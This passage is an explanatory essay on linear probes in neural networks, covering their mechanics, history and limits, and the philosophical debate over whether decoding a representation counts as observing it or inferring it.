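# What linear probing of neural network representations can and cannot establish

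## What a linear probe is and what is concluded from one

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The network stays fixed while the probe learns. For example, a probe might use a language model's internal activity on a sentence to predict whether the subject is singular or plural, or whether the sentence is true. The method dates from the mid-2010s and has spread because it takes little compute and works on almost any network. When a probe scores well, researchers write that the network "encodes" the property, "represents" it, or sometimes "knows" it. These are different claims, and a high score supports some of them far better than others.

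### Layers, activations and the score

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, written h. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is good enough for some task, such as predicting the next word, but nobody specifies what the activations in between should contain.

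A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers at every layer. BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers per token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning on its own. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) recall a unit in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. They explain that this is partly because linear operations work equally well in many coordinate systems, so a network can spread one piece of information over many numbers. A probe therefore uses a weighted combination of all the numbers in the list.

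For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Take an activation of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 1×2 + (−1)×1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and 0.5 becomes about 0.62. If positive scores stand for "plural", this probe gives the plural a probability of 62 per cent.

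The same sum can be read geometrically. The activations with a score of zero form a line in the plane, where the first number exceeds the second by 0.5. The probe classifies activations on one side of this line as "plural" and those on the other as "singular". The score changes when an activation moves in the direction of w but not when it moves at right angles to w, so (2, 1), (3, 2) and (102, 101) all get the same score. An activation of 768 numbers can change in 767 independent directions without changing the score, and the probe cannot detect anything the network does with those directions.

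For a property with several possible values, such as part of speech, the probe has one set of weights for each value, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a numerical quantity, the probe outputs its score directly, which makes it an ordinary linear regression.

### How a probing experiment runs

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the farmer knows" and "the farmers know." A model needs the subject's number to predict the right verb form, so number is a convenient property to look for. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) looks for it in BERT, using a probe of exactly the form above with 768 weights. An experiment of this sort has five steps.

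1. Collect sentences and label each one, say 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular. Lasri and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia, in a dataset that marks the subject, the verb and the number of each.
2. Run every sentence through the trained network and store the activation at one layer and one token position. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.
3. Train the probe on most of these stored lists. An algorithm adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the worked example the penalty is 0.47 if the subject really is plural and 0.97 if it is singular. The penalty has no false valleys in which the search could get stuck, an advantage that a probe with layers of its own would lose.
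4. Test the probe on sentences that it has not met. With hundreds of weights and few examples, a probe can fit its training labels by accident, so only the held-out score counts.
5. Repeat the whole thing at other layers and compare.

The choice of position in the second step affects what a probe's success can show. Finding a noun's number at the noun itself is easy, because "clerks" is plural wherever it occurs and looking it up in a dictionary would work nearly as well. Lasri and colleagues found that their probes removed almost all uncertainty about a noun's number at every layer, including the first list, which depends on the word alone. That result reveals very little about the network's processing. At the position of a blanked-out verb, the first list holds nothing about number, since the placeholder is the same for every verb. The probe's success there climbed layer by layer until,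 by the middle of the network, it too removed nearly all the uncertainty. The information must have travelled from other words, so this result does reveal something about the network's processing.

### Where the method came from

Probing developed in several places at once. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that a model assigns to a word based on the contexts in which it occurs. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the best-known illustration of what these vectors capture. If the vector for "man" is subtracted from the vector for "king" and the vector for "woman" is added, the result lies closest to "queen". The early probes tested which grammatical and semantic properties could be predicted from the vectors.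 Other researchers soon probed the internal states of a translation system with no built-in grammar, as well as vectors for whole sentences. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, argued that their approach would work on sentence representations from any model. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, assembled ten probing tasks for simple linguistic features and ran them on three kinds of sentence encoder, trained in eight ways.

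Working in computer vision, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once, and they kept the probes' training from changing the network. Their main result is a comparison across layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw input named the wrong category 99 per cent of the time. The error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers and fell to 31 per cent after the last, with a single rise of one percentage point along the way.

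A probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one, even though each layer works only with what the previous layer passes on and can't hold more information about the picture than the picture itself. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file in hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. On this view, a probe measures how easily the information can be extracted using only weighted sums. This measurement can help find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, a fault that the network's overall performance had hidden.

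There are three reasons to limit a probe to weighted sums, even though a more elaborate probe would often score higher. First, a network's last step is usually a linear classifier, so a linear probe tests whether that kind of classifier could already use an earlier layer. Second, a simple probe is less likely to compute the property itself. Third, many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, which would make a linear probe the natural tool.

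### Five conclusions from one score

Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the probe and the data used to train each. He asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, for example, is high or low. If four subjects in five are singular, a "probe" that always answers "singular", whatever the representation, gets 80 per cent. He also found that researchers took good scores to show the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation, often without defining the words. Suppose a number probe at the verb position gets 95 per cent of its held-out sentences right. People have used results like this to support at least five different claims.

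The most modest conclusion is that the subject's number is decodable, meaning that probes of this kind can recover it from these activations, on data like these, at this accuracy. Even this is false if the probe detected a correlated property instead of the labelled one throughout the test. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which tests language models on grammar, includes the sentence "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", where the noun nearest the verb is plural but the subject is singular. If only five sentences in a hundred contain such a mismatch, a probe that detects the number of the nearest noun scores 95 per cent without ever detecting the subject's number. The remedy is to test on sentences where the two nouns differ in number. Control tasks with random labels address a different worry, that the probe has merely memorised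 words.

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Adi and colleagues reasoned that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, then the vector does not encode it, or does not encode it in a useful way. Only the second claim is defensible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, lists inferring that a property is absent from a low score among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may be too weak.

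Researchers also conclude that training put the property there. This is false if a probe could have read the property just as well from the raw input, or from the same network before training. Alain and Bengio found an example of the second case in their first experiment, which used a small network for recognising handwritten digits. With the network's weights still random, a probe on the input pixels misclassified about 8 per cent of the digits, while a probe further in misclassified only about 2 per cent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, address the first case by counting a structure inside a network as learned only if no equally simple function of the input yields it. They point out that counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a map inside a language model could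 come partly from its text. They also consider a structure less interesting if it can be read straight off the output, because then the task more or less forced it. By that standard, finding the subject's number at the verb position is a modest discovery, since the number can already be read from the model's preference for "knows" over "know".

For anyone who wants to explain or control a network, the most important claim is that later computation uses the property. This claim is false if the direction the probe found has no effect on the following layers. In the two-number example, if the next layer reads only the sum of the two numbers, the network's output is the same for h = (2, 1) and h = (1, 2), because both sum to 3. Yet the probe gives the first a 0.62 probability of being plural, while the second gets a score of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. The probe's accuracy can't reveal this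 problem, because training the probe never involves the network's output. Lasri and colleagues call such an encoding "spurious", and call one that the model uses to make predictions "functional".

Real networks seem to carry information they don't use. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a short list of active features chosen from thousands. In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, they found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered. A probe trained on those nouns could rely on features that don't affect the verb as easily as on those that do. Barez and colleagues say that probing can establish that information is present and suggest what to test next, but cannot support a claim about causes. Raising a probe's accuracy from 95 to 99.9 per cent would not change this.

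Even if later layers use the state, it may not represent the subject's number. A representation stands for something and has its role in the system because it does. The state therefore doesn't represent number if it has its role because it stands for something else that usually goes along with number. For example, one of Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural features turned out to respond specifically to nouns for people, such as "children". Suppose the state takes its "plural" value on the sentence about the farmer among the clerks. The network may be misrepresenting the farmer as plural, or the state may be correctly representing the number of the nearest noun. Both cases count as errors under the probe's label because the researcher decided what the state was supposed to represent.

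A yes-or-no probe also sorts representations into two classes, even if the network explicitly marks only one of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that plural features steer Pythia's verbs more effectively than singular ones do, and suggest that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. A linear probe would score equally well whether the network marked both or only the plural.

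The strongest claim is that the system knows or believes the property. This is false if the state serves only one narrow routine, however faithfully it tracks grammatical number, because a belief in the ordinary sense affects much of what the believer says and does. The word "know" may be harmless for grammar. Millière discusses probing studies under the heading of what language models know about syntax, and few readers will take this to mean that a network has opinions. The word is riskier for truth, because a probe could separate true statements from false ones very well by reading a state that tracks what people commonly write, even if the network believes none of them. Li and colleagues prefer questions that an experiment can settle to questions about whether a network "understands". That is sound advice for most research on probes, but it is hard to follow for anyone who hopes to build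 a lie detector from one, because lying means saying what one believes to be false.

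## Is a decoded representation observed or inferred?

People want to build lie detectors from probes because they hope to observe a system's beliefs directly instead of relying on its output. If a probe did let researchers observe a belief, or a representation of grammatical number, inside a network, they would need no theory to show that networks have such things, just as someone who has seen Jupiter's moons through a telescope needs no argument that they exist. But if researchers only infer the representation from the probe's score, their conclusion is no more secure than the theory that connects the score to the representation. Philosophers have long debated the difference between observation and inference in physics, and more recently whether neuroscientists have observed representations in brains.

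### What counts as observing

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen restricts observation to the human senses. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, quotes him as holding that observation is perception, and that perception is possible for us without instruments. He distinguishes observation from detection with instruments. He still counts looking at Jupiter's moons through a telescope as observation, because astronauts could see them from close up. Nobody could ever get into a position to see an electron, so on his account physicists detect electrons without observing them. The distinction matters to him because he thinks people may remain agnostic about anything no human could perceive.

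Ian Hacking, another philosopher of science, argued against drawing such a strict line. *Technology-Mediated Observation* cites his point in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that high-power microscopes form images through the diffraction and interference of light, whereas normal vision depends on reflection and refraction. These microscopes do more than enlarge what the eye would see, but Hacking did not think this ruled them out as instruments of observation. He also argued that people can know a thing exists without observing it, if they can use it. Physicists had sprayed electrons onto a supercooled ball of niobium to change its electric charge, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, they are real". This position, called entity realism, allows someone to believe in electrons because experimenters use them as tools, without believing any particular theory about electrons.

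Shapere (1982), in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, separated observation from perception altogether. He started from physicists' talk of observing the centre of the sun. On his definition, which Ahmed quotes, we directly observe a thing if information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference. Sunlight fails this test for the sun's centre. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*, the physicist Paul Langacker explains that a photon produced there takes about 10,000 years to bounce to the surface, and by then it reveals little about the reactions that produced it. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so they come straight out. A physicist can therefore directly observe the sun's centre with a neutrino detector but not with an ordinary telescope.

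Shapere thought that physicists using a neutrino detector are still observing, even though they need a great deal of theory to interpret it. He distinguished two senses of "inference". In the logical sense, any conclusion reached by calculation is an inference. In the sense that matters for knowledge, he argued, a conclusion is an inference only if we have a specific reason to doubt it.

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that philosophers had given observation too much importance. They distinguished data, which people can usually observe, from phenomena, which people detect using data and which theories explain. Their main example is the melting point of lead. Repeated measurements give slightly different thermometer readings, even with good equipment, and these readings are the data. The experimenter averages them and reports something like 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees,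 a figure that need not match any single reading. The melting point is therefore estimated rather than observed, on the assumption that the small errors are independent, similar in size and as likely to push a reading up as down. Bogen and Woodward did not mind if scientists said "observe" when they meant "detect", but they argued that settling what the experimenter "really sees" would not help anyone judge whether the estimate is any good.

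### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate representations in the brain, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. The comparison with neurons is important to their case. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, scientists disputed whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. Better staining techniques and electron microscopes helped to settle the question, and scientists could trust those tools without taking a side. Thomson and Piccinini think that representations, too, began as theoretical posits and have since been observed in laboratories.

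On one account, a representation is a state with content and a suitable functional role, meaning that it stands in for something and guides behaviour towards it. A neural signal counts as a sensory representation on this account if it meets three conditions.

1. The signal carries information about some state outside the system.
2. A range of similar signals corresponds systematically to a range of similar outside states.
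3. The system uses these signals to guide its behaviour.

For motor representations, the signal must instead correlate with a future state of the environment, which includes the body. Similar signals must correspond to similar future states, and the signals must cause the movements that bring those states about.

"Carries information" is a weak requirement, since a signal carries the information that something is so whenever it makes that more probable. For a state to have content, Thomson and Piccinini also require a function. On their account, a state represents that a small dark spot is moving left if the system has the function of producing that state so that it carries this information and can guide behaviour accordingly. If the spot is moving upward, or there is no spot, the state misrepresents the world. If the hand misses when an agent is commanded to pick up an orange, the agent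 has failed to carry out the motor command, but the command isn't false.

As evidence, they cite retinal cells that fire when something moves from left to right, and motor cortex neurons that fire more before the hand moves in a particular direction. They also cite prefrontal neurons that keep firing after a stimulus has gone, which could explain how an animal holds something in working memory.

Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, examines similar evidence and finds no structural representations, an important kind of representation. These are inner maps or models that represent something by sharing its structure. Facchin adopts four conditions for them, which a street map of Tokyo also satisfies. Parts of the map correspond one-to-one to parts of the city, with matching relations between them. The better the match, the more the map helps its user get around. Someone who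 has the map in Buenos Aires can still use it to plan, and a user can discover its errors by getting lost.

A single neuron's response does not meet the first condition, because it has no obvious parts that correspond to parts of the stimulus. No neuroscientist claims that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar. The maps on the brain's surface look more promising, since neighbouring patches of the touch area respond to neighbouring parts of the body, but Facchin argues that this layout does not guide behaviour. A neuron's contribution depends on its inputs, connections and firing, so experimenters could in principle move neurons without affecting the animal, provided they kept the connections intact.

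Facchin supports this with a 2016 experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. The connections matched the body's layout in some rats but not in others, and all the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart. This is weaker evidence than Facchin's argument from how neurons work, because the rats with mismatched connections learned more slowly and because the experiment changed the neurons' inputs as well as the layout. Another problem for the one-to-one correspondence is that cells in the hippocampus that respond to an animal's location also respond to smells and to the timing of events. A map is still usable if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if nearly every dot stands for more than one place.

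The last candidate is closest to what a probe works with. Some philosophers locate the structural representation in an activation space, the set of all the responses that a group of neurons can produce, where similar stimuli get similar responses. Facchin replies that this similarity holds between the whole set of responses and the whole set of stimuli, while the first condition requires a similarity between a single response and the thing it represents. By this standard, a language model with a "plural" direction in its activations would not have a structural representation of grammatical number either, but it might have a simpler kind of representation. Facchin notes that neuroscientists usually describe single neurons as indicators, which signal that something is present without modelling it, and Thomson and Piccinini's conditions allow such representations. So Facchin's conclusion, even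 if correct, doesn't refute theirs.

Facchin also makes a concession that matters more for probes. A representation is a relation between a physical state, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what it represents, so someone who looks only at the brain could at best observe the vehicle.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disputes the claim that anyone has observed representations of any kind. Some of her objections concern instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the most common way of finding maps in the human brain, measures changes in blood oxygen, and researchers infer neural activity from those changes. To produce each image, they also average several scans and subtract the results for one task from those for another. Drayson compares this to detecting rain from puddles. A microelectrode measures the voltage of one neuron directly, so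 she accepts that someone could call this observing neural activity.

Not all neural activity represents something. Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that observing a representation means establishing that a signal "fits the criteria". Drayson's main argument is that anyone who applies these criteria is already using a theory of what representations are. The experimenter may observe the activity and its correlation with certain stimuli and behaviour, but needs the theory to infer that the activity represents the stimulus.

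She then presents Thomson and Piccinini with a dilemma. If "observed" excludes inferences of this kind, nobody has observed a neural representation. If it includes such inferences, perhaps people have, but this is only what supporters of representations have always said, that we should believe in representations because our best theory of the brain needs them. That is what it means to call representations theoretical posits. The term isn't dismissive, since scientific realists, who think well-supported theories are at least roughly true, believe in many things that nobody has observed.

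One could object that Drayson's argument would make neurons posits too, since it also takes criteria to decide that a stained shape under a microscope is a neuron. Thomson and Piccinini's claim would then survive, because they claimed only that representations are as real as neurons. The objection has some force, but the criteria for neurons are more settled. Biologists no longer argue about whether neurons are separate cells, while philosophers and cognitive scientists still argue about whether explaining behaviour requires states with content and, if so, what gives a state its content. An inference that rests on a settled theory can come to feel like observation. The inference from neural activity to representation does not yet rest on such a theory, and the inference from a probe's score is much more recent.

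### Changing the surroundings and changing the state

In *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, Nanay (2019) tries to avoid the dispute about observation by applying Hacking's test. He argues that if experimenters can change behaviour by manipulating representations, then representations are real, even if we remain undecided about theories of them. His two criteria are that changes in the mental state must directly influence behaviour, and that the change in behaviour can't be explained as mere processing of the sensory input. The snow buttercup, a flower that follows the sun, fails the second criterion because biologists can explain how it turns without supposing that it represents the sun's position.

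For the first criterion, Nanay cites experiments in which people reached for a target that changed position or size while their hand was moving. They adjusted their reach, usually without noticing the change. For the second, he cites a study of how people grasp matchboxes. In Britain, a box of Swan Vestas is 25 per cent larger than a box of Scottish Bluebell. The experimenters made a Bluebell box the size of a normal Swan box and a Swan box the size of a normal Bluebell box. People opened their fingers less for the enlarged Bluebell box than for a real Swan box of the same size, and more for the shrunken Swan box than for a real Bluebell box. Their grip must have depended partly on what they remembered about the brand.

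Nanay accepts that an opponent might explain even this as learning without representations, so he adds a case that is harder to explain that way. You look at a cup, close your eyes, and hear from a friend that she has moved it 10 centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly reliably. You have to combine the position you remember with what she told you, and Nanay sees no way to explain that without representations.

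Drayson answers that the experimenters changed only the surroundings, by moving a target or swapping a box, and the behaviour changed. The claim that a representation changed in between is a hypothesis that explains the result, perhaps the best one available, so Nanay's argument is another inference to a theoretical posit. Hacking's physicists used electrons to alter the charge on the niobium ball, rather than altering it in some other way and then suggesting electrons as the explanation.

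Drayson finds better examples in Thomson and Piccinini's article, where experimenters did change the internal state. Some electrically stimulated clusters of monkey neurons that respond to motion in one direction, and the monkeys' eyes moved more often in that direction. Others removed tissue from the motor cortex, and the monkeys' reaching and grasping got worse in proportion to the amount removed. Drayson still does not think these experiments showed representations to be real independently of theory. The experimenters manipulated firing rates and brain tissue, and they would need a theory to explain how a firing rate represents a direction of motion. She uses the philosopher Matthias Egg's distinction between detectable properties, which instruments can measure, and auxiliary properties, which only a theoretical model attributes to a thing. A neuron's voltage is detectable, while its content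 is auxiliary. She leaves open whether other experiments could do better, and mentions a promising technique that uses light to switch memory-related neurons on and off.

The distinction between surroundings and internal states also applies to neural networks. Replacing "the farmer" with "the farmers" in the input changes the network's surroundings. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights w to an activation while the network runs changes its internal state (a later section describes the results). An ordinary probing experiment only varies the sentences, so it resembles the reaching experiments and gets no support from entity realism. Interventions on networks are far more precise than stimulation with an electrode in a monkey's brain, but Drayson's second objection still applies. Someone who adds a multiple of w knows exactly how much each activation value has changed, but they need to interpret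 those values to say that they have changed how the network represents the subject's grammatical number.

### The number probe, step by step

Drayson limits her paper to representations in organisms, and Facchin, like Thomson and Piccinini, also writes about nervous systems. None of them extends these arguments to language models. Drayson's complaints about brain scanners clearly do not apply to such models, but her argument about criteria seems to, since it does not depend on neurons. A probe for whether a verb's subject is singular or plural illustrates where inference is needed.

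The experiment begins with the activation, which researchers copy from a computer's memory as 768 numbers. If they run the same sentence through the same network again, they get the same numbers, apart from rounding. Unlike neuroscientists who use brain scans, they do not have to infer activity from blood flow or average over several scans. They also get every number in the layer, whereas a neuroscientist with an electrode gets one neuron or a small cluster. Nobody has a specific reason to doubt these values, so by Shapere's standard the researchers observe them, though van Fraassen would presumably say that they perceive only digits on a screen.

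Decodability is more like the melting point of lead. Suppose the probe classifies 950 of 1,000 held-out sentences correctly. The data are 1,000 right or wrong answers, and no single activation has the property of being 95 per cent decodable. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points, so the probe's accuracy on sentences of this kind probably lies within about 1.4 points of 95 per cent.

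In the lead example, thermometer readings vary because the measurement is imperfect. Here, the activations have negligible measurement error, but a different sample of sentences would have given a slightly different count. The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent, so the true uncertainty could be much larger if they all came from a handful of articles. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct a probe that follows the nearest noun instead of the subject, just as averaging doesn't correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

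The claim that the activation represents number requires more than statistics. Thomson and Piccinini give three conditions for sensory representations. The probe's score supports the condition about information, because certain activations make a plural subject more probable. The condition about a range of similar signals is hard to apply to a property with only two values, and would make more sense for a quantity such as a date or a distance. The score provides no evidence for the remaining condition, that the system uses the signal, because activations that the rest of the network ignores can carry the same information. Thomson and Piccinini's definition also requires the system to have the function of producing this state. The next section discusses whether training can give a network functions in this sense.

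Their two definitions can even give the same activation different contents. Suppose that, in the earlier sentence about the farmer near the clerks, the activation at the blanked-out verb takes its "plural" value and the model then predicts "know". If the activation is a sensory representation, it represents the subject as plural, which is wrong because there is only one farmer. If it is a motor representation, it is a command to produce a plural verb, and the command succeeded because the model produced one. The sentence is still ungrammatical, but on this reading the mistake happened earlier, when the network formed the command.

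Both descriptions fit the same activation, probe score and output. Further experiments might favour one of them. For instance, they could test whether the state also affects how the model interprets a later pronoun, which a command about the verb alone should not do. But inspecting the 768 numbers more closely could not reveal the difference. This is good evidence that Drayson's argument holds for networks as well as brains.

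One can accept this and still treat what the probe finds as real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, discuss the philosopher Frances Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, which combines realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of their content. For a probe, this would mean that the activation pattern really exists, and that researchers call it "number" because the label is useful to them. Mace and Roskies think the two halves of this view fit together uneasily. The combination may do no harm in work on grammar. It is more of a problem for a lie detector, because whether a system is lying should depend on what its internal state means for the system, not on which label researchers find useful.

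### Is a probe like a neutrino detector?

Shapere's account offers the best case for saying that probes let researchers observe representations. He lets observers rely on any amount of background theory, provided that they have no specific reason to doubt it. Physicists need nuclear physics to interpret a neutrino detector, whereas a linear probe only needs multiplication and addition. Nothing interferes with the activations on their way to the probe. If physicists can observe the centre of the sun from the Earth, it seems unfair to say that researchers can't observe a representation stored in their own computer. But this standard is generous. Drayson notes that most philosophers would not say that physicists observe solar neutrinos with a tank of chlorine, because the readings need too much interpretation.

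Even by Shapere's generous standard, it is hard to count the decoded representation as observed, because his definition requires a source that sends the information. If the source is the activation, the researchers have observed an activation. If the source is the subject of the sentence, the information has passed through many layers that mixed it with information about other words, so it is more like the sun's light than its neutrinos. To have observed the network's representation of grammatical number, the researchers would need that representation to be the source. But they were trying to find out whether the network has such a representation, whereas physicists already knew that the sun has a centre.

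Neutrino detectors also rest on a theory that makes precise predictions, and there is no comparable theory of probes. Physicists can explain how reactions in the sun produce neutrinos, how neutrinos travel and how a detector responds to them, so they could calculate how many a detector should register. The early detectors registered too few, and the theory was precise enough for physicists to see that something was missing. They eventually established that many neutrinos change from one type to another on the way, and the first detectors could register only one type. Shapere's favourite example therefore involved more change in transit than anyone had known. With probes, nobody can calculate what accuracy a number probe should reach if a network represents number, or what accuracy it should reach if the network merely carries the information. Researchers can therefore say that a probe found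 a representation whether it reaches 85 or 99 per cent, without contradicting any prediction.

A probe is also hard to calibrate as a detector of representations, because the algorithm that fits its weights to people's labels would find weights for any other property that correlates well enough with the activations. Ahmed discusses the philosopher Jamee Elder's account of gravitational-wave detectors, in which it matters that scientists can intervene on the detector to test and calibrate it. To calibrate a probe this way, researchers would need to know already how the network represents the subject of each test sentence, but they know only whether the subject is plural. A network built by hand to represent grammatical number in a known way could provide the missing cases, although trained networks might not work similarly.

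There are also specific reasons for doubt, which on Shapere's account make a conclusion inferential. The probe may be tracking the number of the nearest noun, the network may never use the direction that the probe found, or the state may be an instruction about the verb rather than a description of the subject. Until these possibilities are ruled out, "this network represents the subject's number" is an inference, even on Shapere's liberal view of observation. *Shapere on Observation*, a reply to his article, argues that his analysis fails to give a sufficient condition for observation, even after repairs that focus on how much the information changes in transit. Probes support this argument, because the activations reach the probe unchanged and researchers still don't know what they mean.

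All of these doubts could be resolved, and researchers who resolve them will have good reason to believe in the representation, whether or not they call it observed. Ahmed argues that calling a result "direct" adds nothing to its credibility, which depends on how reliable the method and the theories behind it are in the particular case. One of Ahmed's examples, taken from the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, is the thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer. People first trusted it because it agreed with their own sense of warm and cold. Later they trusted it enough to use it to correct that sense, and they developed it into the thermometer with the help of assumptions about heat and expansion. Researchers are still at the first stage with probes, which they train on human labels and judge by agreement with those labels. If a probe classifies the farmer as plural when the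 label is singular, they count this as the probe's error. To conclude instead that the probe has correctly detected the network's own mistake about the farmer, they would need a theory of what such states do inside the network, and evidence for that theory other than the probe's accuracy.

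## What a representation must do: the assumed functional role

A theory of what a state does inside a network has to add something to correlation, because correlation alone can't make the state a representation. Two things correlate if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Information theory measures the reduction in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If half the sentences in a test have plural subjects, the uncertainty about grammatical number is one bit. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time, and makes both kinds of error equally often, leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least 0.71 bits about number.

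Mutual information is symmetric, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that this symmetry is a problem for anyone who defines representation as carrying information. A noun's grammatical number carries information about BERT's activations, but nobody thinks that the noun represents them.

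Carrying information is also very common. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. The map represents only the streets, because its owner uses it to find streets and does nothing with it that depends on the ink.

Finally, a representation can be wrong, and correlation alone doesn't account for this. To say that a state misrepresents a sentence's subject, rather than correctly tracking the nearest noun, we need a standard that the state fails to meet. Accounts of representation differ mainly over where this standard comes from.

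### Where content comes from

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides the main theories of representation into those based on information and those based on use. On an informational theory, a neuron represents an edge at a certain angle because its firing correlates with such edges under the relevant conditions. On a use theory, a state represents something because of the processing and behaviour it drives. Chalmers thinks informational theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use theories work better for those concepts but often leave open which of several contents a state has, so theories increasingly combine information and use.

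Neuroscientists also often combine them. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), a pattern of neural activity represents information about the world if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Teleosemantic theories are meant to explain what "function" means in this definition. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Making a thumping noise is an effect of the heart but not its function. A heart that stops pumping fails at its function, and a state that misrepresents something fails in the same way.

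Training could plausibly give a network functions of this kind, since it strengthens whatever reduces the network's prediction errors. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning as well as from natural selection. If the state helped BERT fill in blanked-out verbs by marking plural subjects, and training strengthened it for that reason, then marking plural subjects is plausibly its function. But Harding points out that modern models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that researchers often study tasks for which nobody trained the model. She therefore stipulates the task and defines representation relative to it.

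Part of a teleosemantic claim is historical, namely that training strengthened the state because it marked plurals. A probe trained on the finished network doesn't test this. Training might have produced the state as a by-product, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

Structural theories start from resemblance, as in the inner maps Facchin looked for in the brain. The best-known candidate is the network of place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires mostly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places are strongly connected. Several models of route planning suppose that the rat's brain finds a short route by running through these connections while the rat stays still.

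Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such resemblances are easy to find, because structures of all kinds match one another in some way. He therefore adopts conditions from the philosophers Lee and Calder. The system must undertake a task, the outcome must depend on a component that resembles the things the task is about, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is.

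One of Williams's examples is a 2021 experiment in which Abdou and colleagues compared BERT's activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match. Williams says such a match could be a coincidence, or could arise because both structures match a third one. For instance, people may write about similar colours in similar contexts, so the activations match patterns of word use and only indirectly match the colours. Williams still thinks a language model could represent things in the world if it exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. But a model that only receives and produces text may not perform the right sort of task.

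Structural theories of representation suit colours, dates and places better than grammatical number, because singular and plural are only two values and any two distinct states can be paired with them. A state that represents "plural" must therefore do so mostly because of the information it carries and how the network uses it.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have drawn conclusions from linear classifiers for longer than language model researchers have. In a typical experiment, a scanner records the responses of many small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at stripes tilted one way or the other. A classifier then learns to tell from the pattern of responses which stripes the person saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that the field relies on a rule they call the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from patterns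 of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent it.

1. If a classifier can tell the patterns apart, they contain information about what the person saw.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own decoding, because a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs. What the classifier can read, the brain can therefore read too.

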